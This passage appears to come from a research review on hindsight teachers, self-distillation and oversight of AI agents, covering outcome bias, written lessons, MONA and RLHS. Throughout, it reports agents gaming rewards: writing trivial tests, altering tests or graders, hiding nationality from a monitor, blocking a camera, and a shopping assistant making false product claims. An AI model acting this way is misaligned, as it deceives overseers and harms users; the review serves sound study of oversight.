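Like an idealised update under the reverse KL divergence, the step moves a tenth of the way toward the teacher in log-probability. It takes probability mostly from the mediocre answer, and much of this goes to the bad answer because the student hardly ever gives the excellent one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a forward form of the loss avoids this problem. With that form, the same small step would add a tenth of the teacher's probabilities to nine-tenths of the student's and raise the average reward to 0.470. But their guarantee assumes that the reward depends only on the task and the response.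 In the coin game it also depends on a hidden coin, and copying the teacher still fails.

RLSD updates only tokens that the student wrote, so a phrase that only the teacher would use isn't directly reinforced. The hidden answer can still affect the direction of learning, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it can't. The update to the weights is a sum over many tokens, and the answer changes the size of each token's contribution, which changes the direction of the sum. The limits on the teacher's influence keep this effect small.

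They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, many of them mathematical. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added together | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD's teacher received only the final answer, while OPSD's received complete solutions from a much larger model, so the comparison changes both the teacher's information and the way the student uses it. Adding the two losses together did worse than GRPO alone, so the way a trainer combines the teacher with the reward matters.

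### What carries over to agents

The evidence on lost hesitation comes from mathematics, and the evidence on leaked phrases comes mostly from mathematics and questions about images. DemoPSD's results come from science questions, and Robert and Qader leave tool-using agents out of their review. Experiments with agents have shown related harms. Full demonstrations made customer-service agents worse, and a teacher that already had a key fact gave lower scores to most of the useful searches. Methods that use the RLSD rule have beaten GRPO on household and shopping tasks, but those results measure task success, not leakage.

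Agents often show hesitation through actions, such as running a test again, opening a file or asking the user, so a count of words like "wait" would miss much of it. A trainer could count these checks on the same tasks before and after training, and see whether the failures they would have caught become more common. Losing the checks could harm an agent's work more than it would harm a model's work on a mathematics problem, because the problem already contains everything the model needs, while an agent may have no way to find out what a file contains except by opening it. However, a failed command can return an error message even if the agent never thought to check, and the mathematics model gets no such help.

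## Does a teacher that knows the result mistake luck for good judgement?

A hindsight teacher can also misjudge an action, because luck can make a good decision fail or a poor one succeed. Suppose an agent migrates the library carefully, after reading every place that calls the old function, and the test run then fails because the network drops during a download. A teacher that reads the record may look for the mistake in the agent's work. If it criticises the careful approach, the student learns to be less careful.

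Psychologists have studied two errors of this kind. *Outcome bias* means judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made. A teacher with this bias could assign a tiny probability to the network dropping and still rate the agent's decision as poor. *Hindsight bias* means overestimating, after learning a result, how predictable it was. A teacher with this bias would treat the drop as something the agent should have expected.

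### The original experiments

The classic demonstration of hindsight bias is in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group then estimated the probability of four possible results. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that said which result had happened. The sentence was false for three of these groups. English-speaking students who weren't told a result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, students gave a result a higher probability if they had been told it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

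The result also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated this detail 5.78, those who read of a Gurkha victory 4.11, and those who read no result 4.28. A teacher looking for the decisive step in a failed run could make the same mistake, because knowing that the run failed may make an ordinary step look decisive.

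Fischhoff then told other students to answer as if they didn't know the result. They still rated the reported result 9.2 points higher, which was not significantly less than before. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this work and one successful attempt. The successful attempt had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the result.

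To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to tell people the odds so that the result can't change their estimates. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this with medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this decision on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven such pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher after the good result in 44% of comparisons and lower in 9%. Of eight students asked whether results should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

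Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed, but nobody can have such hidden knowledge about a gamble on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students judged a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated people who declined a gamble about five points higher when it would have lost than when it would have won. A teacher that compares an agent's action with an untried alternative could likewise let the alternative's outcome bias its judgement of the action.

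In the last experiment, outcome bias led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Participants imagined a partner drawing cards for both of them, with each of them winning $20 for every red card. The partner drew first from a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. Of the participants whose partner won both draws, and so had switched unwisely, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose again and 1 became less willing. Of those whose partner lost both, after switching sensibly, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

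*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online and again found that results affected the ratings. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch) reports that outcome bias and hindsight bias affect evaluations independently. If so, giving a teacher the true odds might remove its hindsight bias but not its outcome bias.

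Baron and Hershey accept that a result is sometimes fair evidence, because it can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew or about odds that nobody knew beforehand. A hindsight teacher can read everything the agent had read, so it rarely needs the result to work out what information the agent had. But the odds are often unknown. Nobody has a record of how often a particular edit to a particular program breaks it, so a failed test should change the teacher's assessment of that edit.

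### The same errors in language models

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave four language models an experiment that other researchers had run on people. Each model read about a risky act and estimated the chance of harm. After being told whether harm had occurred, it answered six questions about probability, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

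The standard measure of such an effect, *Cohen's d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The largest effect in people was 0.83. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed effects between 1.43 and 5.97 on all six questions. Gemini Pro showed large effects only on the two probability questions, but it gave just 28 usable sets of answers. The models' answers varied about half as much as people's, which by itself would nearly double d. The smallest of these effects may therefore reflect a difference between averages no larger than people's, but the largest clearly reflect a bigger one. The questions about blame and punishment are weaker evidence of bias than the others, because a legal system can have reasons to punish worse results more severely. All four models date from 2023.

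Newer evidence comes from medicine. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compares clinical AI systems that receive a patient's record step by step with systems that receive all of it at once. With stepwise records, 627 of 4,321 failure tags (15%) marked claims that the evidence at the time of the decision didn't support. With complete records, 1,622 of 5,700 did (28%). Every item of evidence carried a random four-character code, so a system that cited the code of a later item had certainly used hindsight. This test gives only a minimum count, since a system can use later evidence without citing it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) also cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models changed their judgements when they saw complete clinical timelines.

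### Lessons from an unlucky run

Nakayashiki's own experiment tests whether a chance result can affect an agent's next decision through a written lesson. Some agents keep notes on what they learned from past runs and read them before later ones. The experiment used 11 models from 2026 and a slightly modified version of the note-writing instructions from one such system, ReasoningBank.

It covered 256 invented worlds. In each, an agent had to repeat a routine task, such as sending invoices, and could use either of two tools. A log showed how each tool had done in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of them and the worse one in 50–70%. The experiment then had three steps:

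1. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error.
2. A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it.
3. A new session of the same model read the task, the log, the previous result and one note, then chose a tool for the next run. The note was the lesson, a lesson from the same run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool.

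The log should make the choice easy. Suppose the better tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs. One more failure lowers its success rate from 0.900 to 0.897. If the other tool has succeeded in 180 of 300 runs, the better tool would have to fail 150 times in a row to drop to the same rate, 0.600. One failure is much more informative about a tool with no record. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for such cases, estimates the success rate as (successes + 1)/(runs + 2), so a single failure lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/3.

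After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they had read the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they had read either the irrelevant fact or a lesson from a successful run. The lesson had this effect only when the failure was also reported. When the models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases.

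Some of these choices were defensible. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent and one-off. There the lesson added 4.2 percentage points to the effect of the failure, and choosing the worse tool was a clear mistake. In the other half, which had no such statement, the lesson added 18.1 points, and a model could reasonably wonder whether the fault was still there. But with success rates of 90% and 60%, switching to the worse tool makes sense only if the chance of a lasting fault is above one in three, because at one in three the better tool would still work 2/3 × 90% = 60% of the time. The lesson also contained no evidence about the tools beyond what the model could already read.

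After a lucky success of the worse tool, the models chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The estimated effect was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to +0.5. This makes a large average effect very unlikely in these worlds, but the models still had a log that favoured the other tool, and an agent without one might trust a lucky success much more. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain why failures and successes had different effects. ReasoningBank's instructions to the writer after a failure are to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong.

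Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions. One adds a three-sentence note telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known before the result. The other uses a single instruction after successes and failures alike, and invites the writer to say so if nothing needs to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with added note | Lesson from single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
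|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
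| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither helped every model, and they had little effect on Mistral Large 4. Each model wrote the lessons it later read, so a model could have a high rate because it wrote bad advice or because it misapplied good advice.

One of Qwen's lessons illustrates the second possibility. After a backup tool failed, Qwen advised trying the other tool immediately, within the same run. This is sensible advice for recovering from an error, but the new session applied it to the next day's run and started with the worse tool, although the log recorded 196 successes in 365 runs for that tool and 309 in 365 for the better one. Claude Opus 5.5 described a similar failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and its new session kept the better tool.

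Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed the bare instruction to use the worse tool, but both followed some of the lessons. A developer who tested only whether a model resists bad instructions would have missed the problem.

The experiment tested written lessons and changed no model's weights, which is an important difference from distillation. A written lesson can have its full effect on an agent even if it comes from a single unlucky run, whereas one training example moves the weights slightly and thousands of others may cancel it. Still, several current models turned a chance failure into advice that harmed the next decision. This evidence about their judgement applies to distillation too, because a hindsight teacher that writes diagnoses of failed runs does a similar task.

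### When luck averages out

A teacher can confuse luck with judgement in every single run and still train a good student. Suppose tool A works 90% of the time and tool B 60%, and a monitor has to judge each proposed use. Its teacher looks only at the result. It gives "stop" a probability of 90% after a failure and 10% after a success, whichever tool the agent used. As before, the student learns the averages:

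- for tool A, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%
- for tool B, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

The student correctly learns to be more suspicious of B, even though its teacher criticised A after every unlucky run and approved B after every lucky one. The same holds for outcome scores.

The smaller the gap between the actions' success rates, the more results this takes. The average of n independent results has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true success rate. For tool A, that is 30 percentage points with one result, 9.5 with ten and 3 with a hundred. A student rarely meets the same situation a hundred times, so it has to generalise across similar ones. HiSentinel depends on this generalisation because each of its labels rests on a single continuation. A student that memorises training cases will also memorise the effects of chance on their results.

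More results don't help if they all contain the same error. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct solutions every time, so a teacher that relies on them will criticise the same good work in every run. A hundred runs during one network outage are also much weaker evidence than a hundred runs on different days.

The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to judge from results. If an action destroys data once in 1,000 uses, it has an 82% chance of doing no harm in 200 runs (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). In that case, a teacher that goes only by results would approve it every time, and a student would learn that it is safe. A better teacher would know from general knowledge what the action can do and object to it even after a success.

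### Diagnosing only the failures

Averaging also requires training data with successes and failures in their natural proportions. Some methods have the teacher diagnose only failed runs, since that is where the mistakes should be. If an action works nine times in ten, the teacher then criticizes it for the one failure and gives it no credit for the nine successes.

Suppose an agent already prefers tool A and uses it in 950 of 1,000 runs:

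| | Runs | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Tool B | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A teacher that reads all the runs can see that tool A succeeds 90% of the time and tool B 60%. If it reads only the failures, it sees 95 runs in which A failed and 20 in which B did. If it blames the tool each time, it criticises A nearly five times as often as B, even though A is the better tool, because the agent uses A more.

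In a simple model, each failed run moves the same small amount of probability from the tool the student used to the other one. If p is the share of runs in which the student uses A, the student moves away from A at a rate proportional to 0.1p and toward it at a rate proportional to 0.4(1 − p). These rates balance at p = 0.8, so training reduces the student's use of A from 95% of runs to 80%, and its success rate from 88.5% to 84%. More data won't correct this, because the error comes from which runs the teacher reads.

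Training only on successes doesn't have this fault. Of the 885 successful runs in the table, 855 used tool A, so a student that copied them would use A 96.6% of the time. Each further round would multiply the odds of using A by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. But the student would learn nothing about how to repair its failures, which is the main reason for diagnosing them.

Failure-only methods have still done well in experiments. HINT-SD clearly beat GRPO on function-calling tasks. One likely reason is that failures in such simulated tasks mostly come from real mistakes, because the same correct call normally gives the same result. HINT-SD also lets the teacher choose which steps to correct, so a failed run doesn't automatically count against its sound steps. AHEAD adds its diagnoses of failed runs to a reward that still counts the successes, and UniOPSD compares a failed attempt with a successful one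 at the same task. A direct test of the danger would add random tool errors to one of these benchmarks and measure whether the agent starts to abandon sound actions.

How a trainer asks for the diagnosis probably matters too. Nakayashiki cites work by Su Wang and colleagues on systems that rewrite the software around an agent. Those systems added protections against failures that had never happened when, among other conditions, their instructions assumed there were failures to fix. A teacher should therefore be free to conclude that nothing was wrong. In the two-tool model, if the teacher recognises three-quarters of A's failures as bad luck but still criticises the other quarter and all of B's failures, the balance point rises from 80% to 94%.

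### Running the same step again

A more direct way to separate luck from judgement is to return to the same state, repeat the action, and see what happens, as Canale and Soulis did in their simulated online shop. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Nakayashiki, argue that an agent learning from its own single runs can't tell a chance failure from a real misunderstanding because it has nothing to compare the failure with.

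A few repeats are enough to identify an action that can't work. An edit with a syntax error will fail every time, while an action that works 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three repeats. But an action that works only 60% of the time still has a 94% chance. A successful repeat therefore shows that an action that failed can work, but not that it was the best choice.

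Comparing two actions that both work sometimes takes many more runs. The difference between two success rates q₁ and q₂, each measured over n runs, has a standard error of

√( [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / n ).

With five repeats each, as in Canale and Soulis's experiments, the standard error of the difference between rates of 90% and 60% is 26 points, nearly as large as the true difference of 30. About 15 repeats each would make the difference twice its standard error. Rates of 90% and 85% would need about 350 repeats each to reach the same ratio. A trainer can pool results from many similar steps, so individual labels don't have to be this precise. But a teacher that writes a confident diagnosis from five repeats will often be explaining a difference that is due to chance.

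Some actions also make a repeat impossible, since nobody can take back a sent email or a completed payment. Even where repeats are possible, a trainer has to reserve computation for the steps where they matter most, such as those where the teacher strongly criticises an action that looked reasonable beforehand.

### Telling the teacher to judge by what was known

The simplest remedy is to let the teacher read the result but tell it not to hold bad luck against the agent. Fischhoff found that this kind of instruction worked poorly on students. In a further experiment, he asked students to guess the estimates of others who hadn't known the result, and knowing it still raised their guesses for that result by 8.7 points. For models that write lessons, Nakayashiki's added note reduced bad choices by about a third on average. It eliminated them for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but made little difference to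 Qwen 3.8 Max and didn't help Mistral Large 4.

Showing the judge both possible results may work better for some models. When Almeida and colleagues showed models the good and bad endings together, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro no longer gave the two endings significantly different ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence. GPT-4 still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. For Claude 2.1, the ending's effects on recklessness and negligence shrank but remained large, and for Llama 2 most effects grew. A trainer could also show a hindsight teacher an invented ending in which the action succeeded, but would have to check the effect on each model.

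The random codes in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* could also be used to check whether a teacher follows its instructions. A trainer could label every step of a run with a random code and require the teacher to cite the steps that support its verdict. If the verdict is that the agent should have known better, but the teacher cites only an error message that appeared after the agent's decision, the trainer can discard the verdict or ask for another. As in the medical study, this would catch hindsight only when the teacher cites the later steps it relied on.

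These instructions can also do harm if they make the teacher dismiss results it should learn from. In Nakayashiki's worlds every failure was temporary, so ignoring it was always safe. The experiment didn't include any permanently broken tools, which a student that treats each failure as bad luck would keep calling. The single instruction reduced bad choices the most on average, but its option to change nothing might also make a model slower to abandon a broken tool. Adding permanently broken tools to the same 256 worlds would show how much useful learning each instruction prevents.

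## Should an AI system's overseer judge it with or without knowledge of the results?

A teacher told to allow for luck still sees the result. Some researchers would go further and hide the result from the overseer, the person or model whose judgements train an AI system. Others think hiding it is more dangerous than showing it. Two papers from January 2025 argue for these opposing views, each with experiments.

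### Advice that pleases now and harms later

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it. The value of advice depends on what happens to someone who follows it, so the rater has to guess that value. The chatbot can influence the guess, for example by making a product sound better than it is.

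*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this question with a shopping assistant. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see the products' features. The customer's benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough gets 0.8.

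During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and supplied the ratings. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after Llama had simulated what followed the purchase, such as the customer finding out whether the television had 8K. Liang and colleagues call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

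An assistant with 7 billion parameters, trained on immediate ratings, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. At least 71% of its customers must therefore have bought something that failed their requirement. Training with simulated hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. In one conversation about televisions, none of which had 8K, the first assistant claimed that two did, while the second correctly said that none did.

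The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the assistant's own small model simulated the results, the benefit was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator can work without access to the conversation, so its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said. The assistant therefore gains nothing by raising false hopes.

They also tested two assistants, trained in these two ways, on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

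| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so they did not indicate which assistant was better. Turtel and colleagues make a related argument for training forecasters on real events, since a later event provides new evidence that a judge's opinion, formed by rereading the forecaster's own material, does not.

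Participants who bought nothing received no further information. This is a weakness because a customer who is wrongly talked out of a good purchase may never find out, and so has no reason to lower the assistant's rating. Liang and colleagues also trained a version whose rater had full information about the results, but nobody has that information outside a simulation.

### Results that only look good

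The opposing case concerns *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not have wanted. It is hardest to catch when it takes several steps, none of which is enough on its own. Suppose a coding agent sets the test suite to skip slow tests, which seems reasonable, and much later makes an edit that would have failed one of them. The suite passes, and if training rewards that result, it reinforces both steps.

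Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop later results from influencing how the agent learns earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains it on

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can spend a long time on this forecast and consult other people, but must not use what the action actually led to. Skipping the slow tests then earns approval only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that the overseer can see the point of each step.

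Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three simple settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent's tests and code were scored in the same way, but training didn't reward its tests for the code's later success. It earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

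In the second setting, the agent had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The "correct" answers were deliberately biased by nationality. An agent that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent trained in the ordinary way scored higher, and changing only the nationality in an application changed its decisions. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor almost never noticed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

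The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can get more reward by first blocking the camera that watches it. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the results released for this setting. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

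In a further experiment that is especially relevant to hindsight teachers, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan setting with an observed result. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it went back to signalling nationality. Short-sighted training therefore didn't help once the approval depended on results.

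Rewarding results doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by secretly coordinating their bids. The agents tried this during ordinary training but didn't settle on it.

### The cost of relying on forecasts

An overseer who can't see results will reject good ideas that look bad. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have found it hard to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval matches how well the expert would do from each point on. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on how well the overseer forecasts results.

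Heath's follow-up shows how large the loss can be. It used small models trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating in place of a perfect overseer. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, so longer training might help, and most configurations had a single run. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent with so little ability would rarely manage to cheat.

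Forecasts also don't solve the problem in the shopping experiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its overseer too optimistic about an action. In discussing RLHS, they class flattery as single-step reward hacking, which MONA isn't meant to prevent. They would rather give overseers better tools for judging an action in advance than use hindsight, which they think would encourage multi-step reward hacking in very capable systems. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking.

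### Can the system change the measure?

The two papers differ mainly on whether an overseer can trust the recorded result to measure what people wanted. In the shop, nothing the assistant says can change whether a television has 8K, so hindsight corrects the overseer's mistakes. In the programming task, the agent writes the tests that later determine its score, so hindsight carries the agent's manipulation of that score into the overseer's judgment.

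This suggests, though neither paper puts it this way, that an overseer can decide whether to use the result by asking if the system could have produced the same record without doing what people wanted. If it couldn't have, hiding the result throws away good evidence, but otherwise the overseer needs an independent check before using it.

Farquhar and colleagues rank forms of approval by how much they depend on results. At one end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help with the overseer's own plan. At the other, the overseer scores the whole run after it finishes, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. A hindsight teacher is close to this second end, but unlike a plain score, it can take into account how the result came about. For example, if the teacher sees that the agent turned off the slow tests, it can penalize that action even though the suite passed.

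The risk also depends on whose runs the teacher reads. HiSentinel learned from other agents' runs, so it couldn't influence the results in its own training data. In on-policy self-distillation, the student produces the runs, so a trick that fools the teacher in one round becomes more likely in the next. An agent could similarly learn to fool a monitor if a developer later rewarded the agent for avoiding the monitor's alarms. The loan agent learned to hide nationality from a monitor in much this way, although it still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward.

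### When the tests pass for the wrong reason

A hindsight teacher that relies on a faulty measure trains its student to make the same errors. Suppose 100 recorded runs of the library migration contain an edit to a failing test. In 20 of them the test was out of date, and in the other 80 the agent weakened a valid test. All 100 runs end with a passing suite. A teacher that judges by that result gives "allow" a probability of 90% every time, and so does its student. A teacher that recognised the 80 bad edits and gave them 10% would train its student to give "allow" a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Using more runs would reduce errors caused by chance, but it wouldn't reduce this one.

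Such passes are common enough to matter. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave current models coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions or each other, so no honest solution can pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%) by writing code to fit the faulty test. These tasks were designed to tempt an agent to cheat, so the rate on ordinary work is probably much lower.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, examined a model's runs on ordinary training tasks and recorded how often the tests counted each kind of run as solved:

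| What the agent did | Share of runs | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Altered the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altered the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitted its code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Retrieved an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs in which the agent altered the tests succeeded less often than average, but nearly half still counted as solved, and they made up about 3% of all solved runs. Some of these may also have contained a correct solution. Runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution succeeded more often than average, so a teacher that relied on results would probably encourage retrieval.

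A teacher that reads the whole record has a good chance of noticing cheating. In Ghosh's main study, a language-model judge that could read the full record caught all 55 dishonest passes and flagged 5 of 202 honest ones. Fixed rules applied to the same kind of record caught only 27 of the 55 dishonest passes. The judge also caught all 140 dishonest runs Ghosh had scripted, many of them disguised. However, the judge was looking for cheating and read a record that the agent couldn't edit. A teacher asked only whether an action helped to complete the task may not look for cheating. Zhao and colleagues partly allowed for this by including in HiSentinel's dataset points where an intervention could stop an agent from wrongly claiming success.

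Developers can also protect the measure itself. The grading system in *FrogNano* (2026) discards an agent's changes to the hidden tests before running them, so weakening those tests has no effect on the result. The Qwen Team filtered out tasks with unsuitable tests and monitored how agents reached their solutions. On three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Filtering is difficult, though. Of the tasks whose tests the team's best automated judge approved, human annotators had marked about a quarter as mismatched.

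*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that a correct result doesn't make every step correct. An agent might weaken a test and then fix the program properly. The program would pass the original test once it was restored, and a careless teacher could give the tampering some of the credit.

Self-distillation has no built-in protection against this. Agrawal and colleagues state its central assumption, that feedback makes the teacher at least as good as the student at the real task. A report of passing tests can break that assumption if the agent has changed the tests. A teacher's errors about rare behaviour can also spread. In one experiment in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher gave high scores to a few badly flawed responses, and training made such responses more common. That teacher was a separate model without hindsight, but a hindsight teacher that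 gave high scores to a rare trick could have the same effect.

### Harms that the records don't contain

An accurate record can still leave out the harms that matter most. If an action goes well in all of n independent records, its failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. HiSentinel trained on 5,680 decision points. Even if all of them had involved the same kind of action and none had ended in disaster, the risk of disaster could be about 1 in 1,900. For a kind of action that appears only 50 times, with no disasters, it could be about 6%.

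The labels may also miss harm outside the task, because GPT-5.5 judged interventions by whether they would help the agent complete it. Deleting someone else's backup to free disk space might help complete the task, so an annotator that followed the instructions closely could allow it. The "pause" examples only partly address this problem, because many come from agents that stopped to ask on their own, and the danger comes from agents that don't. No experiment has directly tested this concern, which is based on how the dataset was built, but HiSentinel's modest score on the safety test R-Judge is consistent with it.

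When a monitor blocks an action, the records don't show what the action would have done. If a developer retrains the monitor on those records, it may therefore keep blocking actions unnecessarily. Rerunning blocked actions in a copy of the environment would help, but only if the copy includes whatever those actions could have damaged.

Some harms appear only after the record ends. An edit can pass every test and contain a security flaw that an attacker finds a year later. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. If each step's value lies between r_min and r_max, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the error in comparing two options is at most

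γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a rater who sees 100 steps can miss up to 36% of the largest possible difference, and one who sees 500 steps can miss up to 0.7%. But this bound shrinks only because the formula gives late harms little weight. If a harm next year matters as much as one today, γ is 1 and there is no bound. Simulating the later consequences could help, but only if the simulation includes the flaw. Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated chains of events.

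The case for judging an action before its result is known is clearest when the harm would be irreversible. Farquhar and colleagues note that correcting a system after it misbehaves works only if developers notice the problem, can fix it and can replace the system before it does serious damage. A developer shouldn't let an agent wipe a production database just to get a training example. The developer can require approval for every such action because of what it could do, no matter how often similar actions have gone well. This delays harmless actions, but it doesn't require a disaster to happen first.

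An overseer's training records can also come from agents unlike the one it will judge. HiSentinel helped three coding agents, but all worked on similar repository tasks. Some lessons do carry over to new tasks. After training only on shopping conversations, Liang and colleagues' hindsight-trained assistant improved from 0.44 to 0.50 on tests for invented facts, while the one trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43. However, agents can differ sharply in the mistakes they make. On Ghosh's impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, while Sonnet passed 21.7%. A monitor trained on runs by Opus and Haiku would have had very few examples of dishonest passes to learn from before checking Sonnet.
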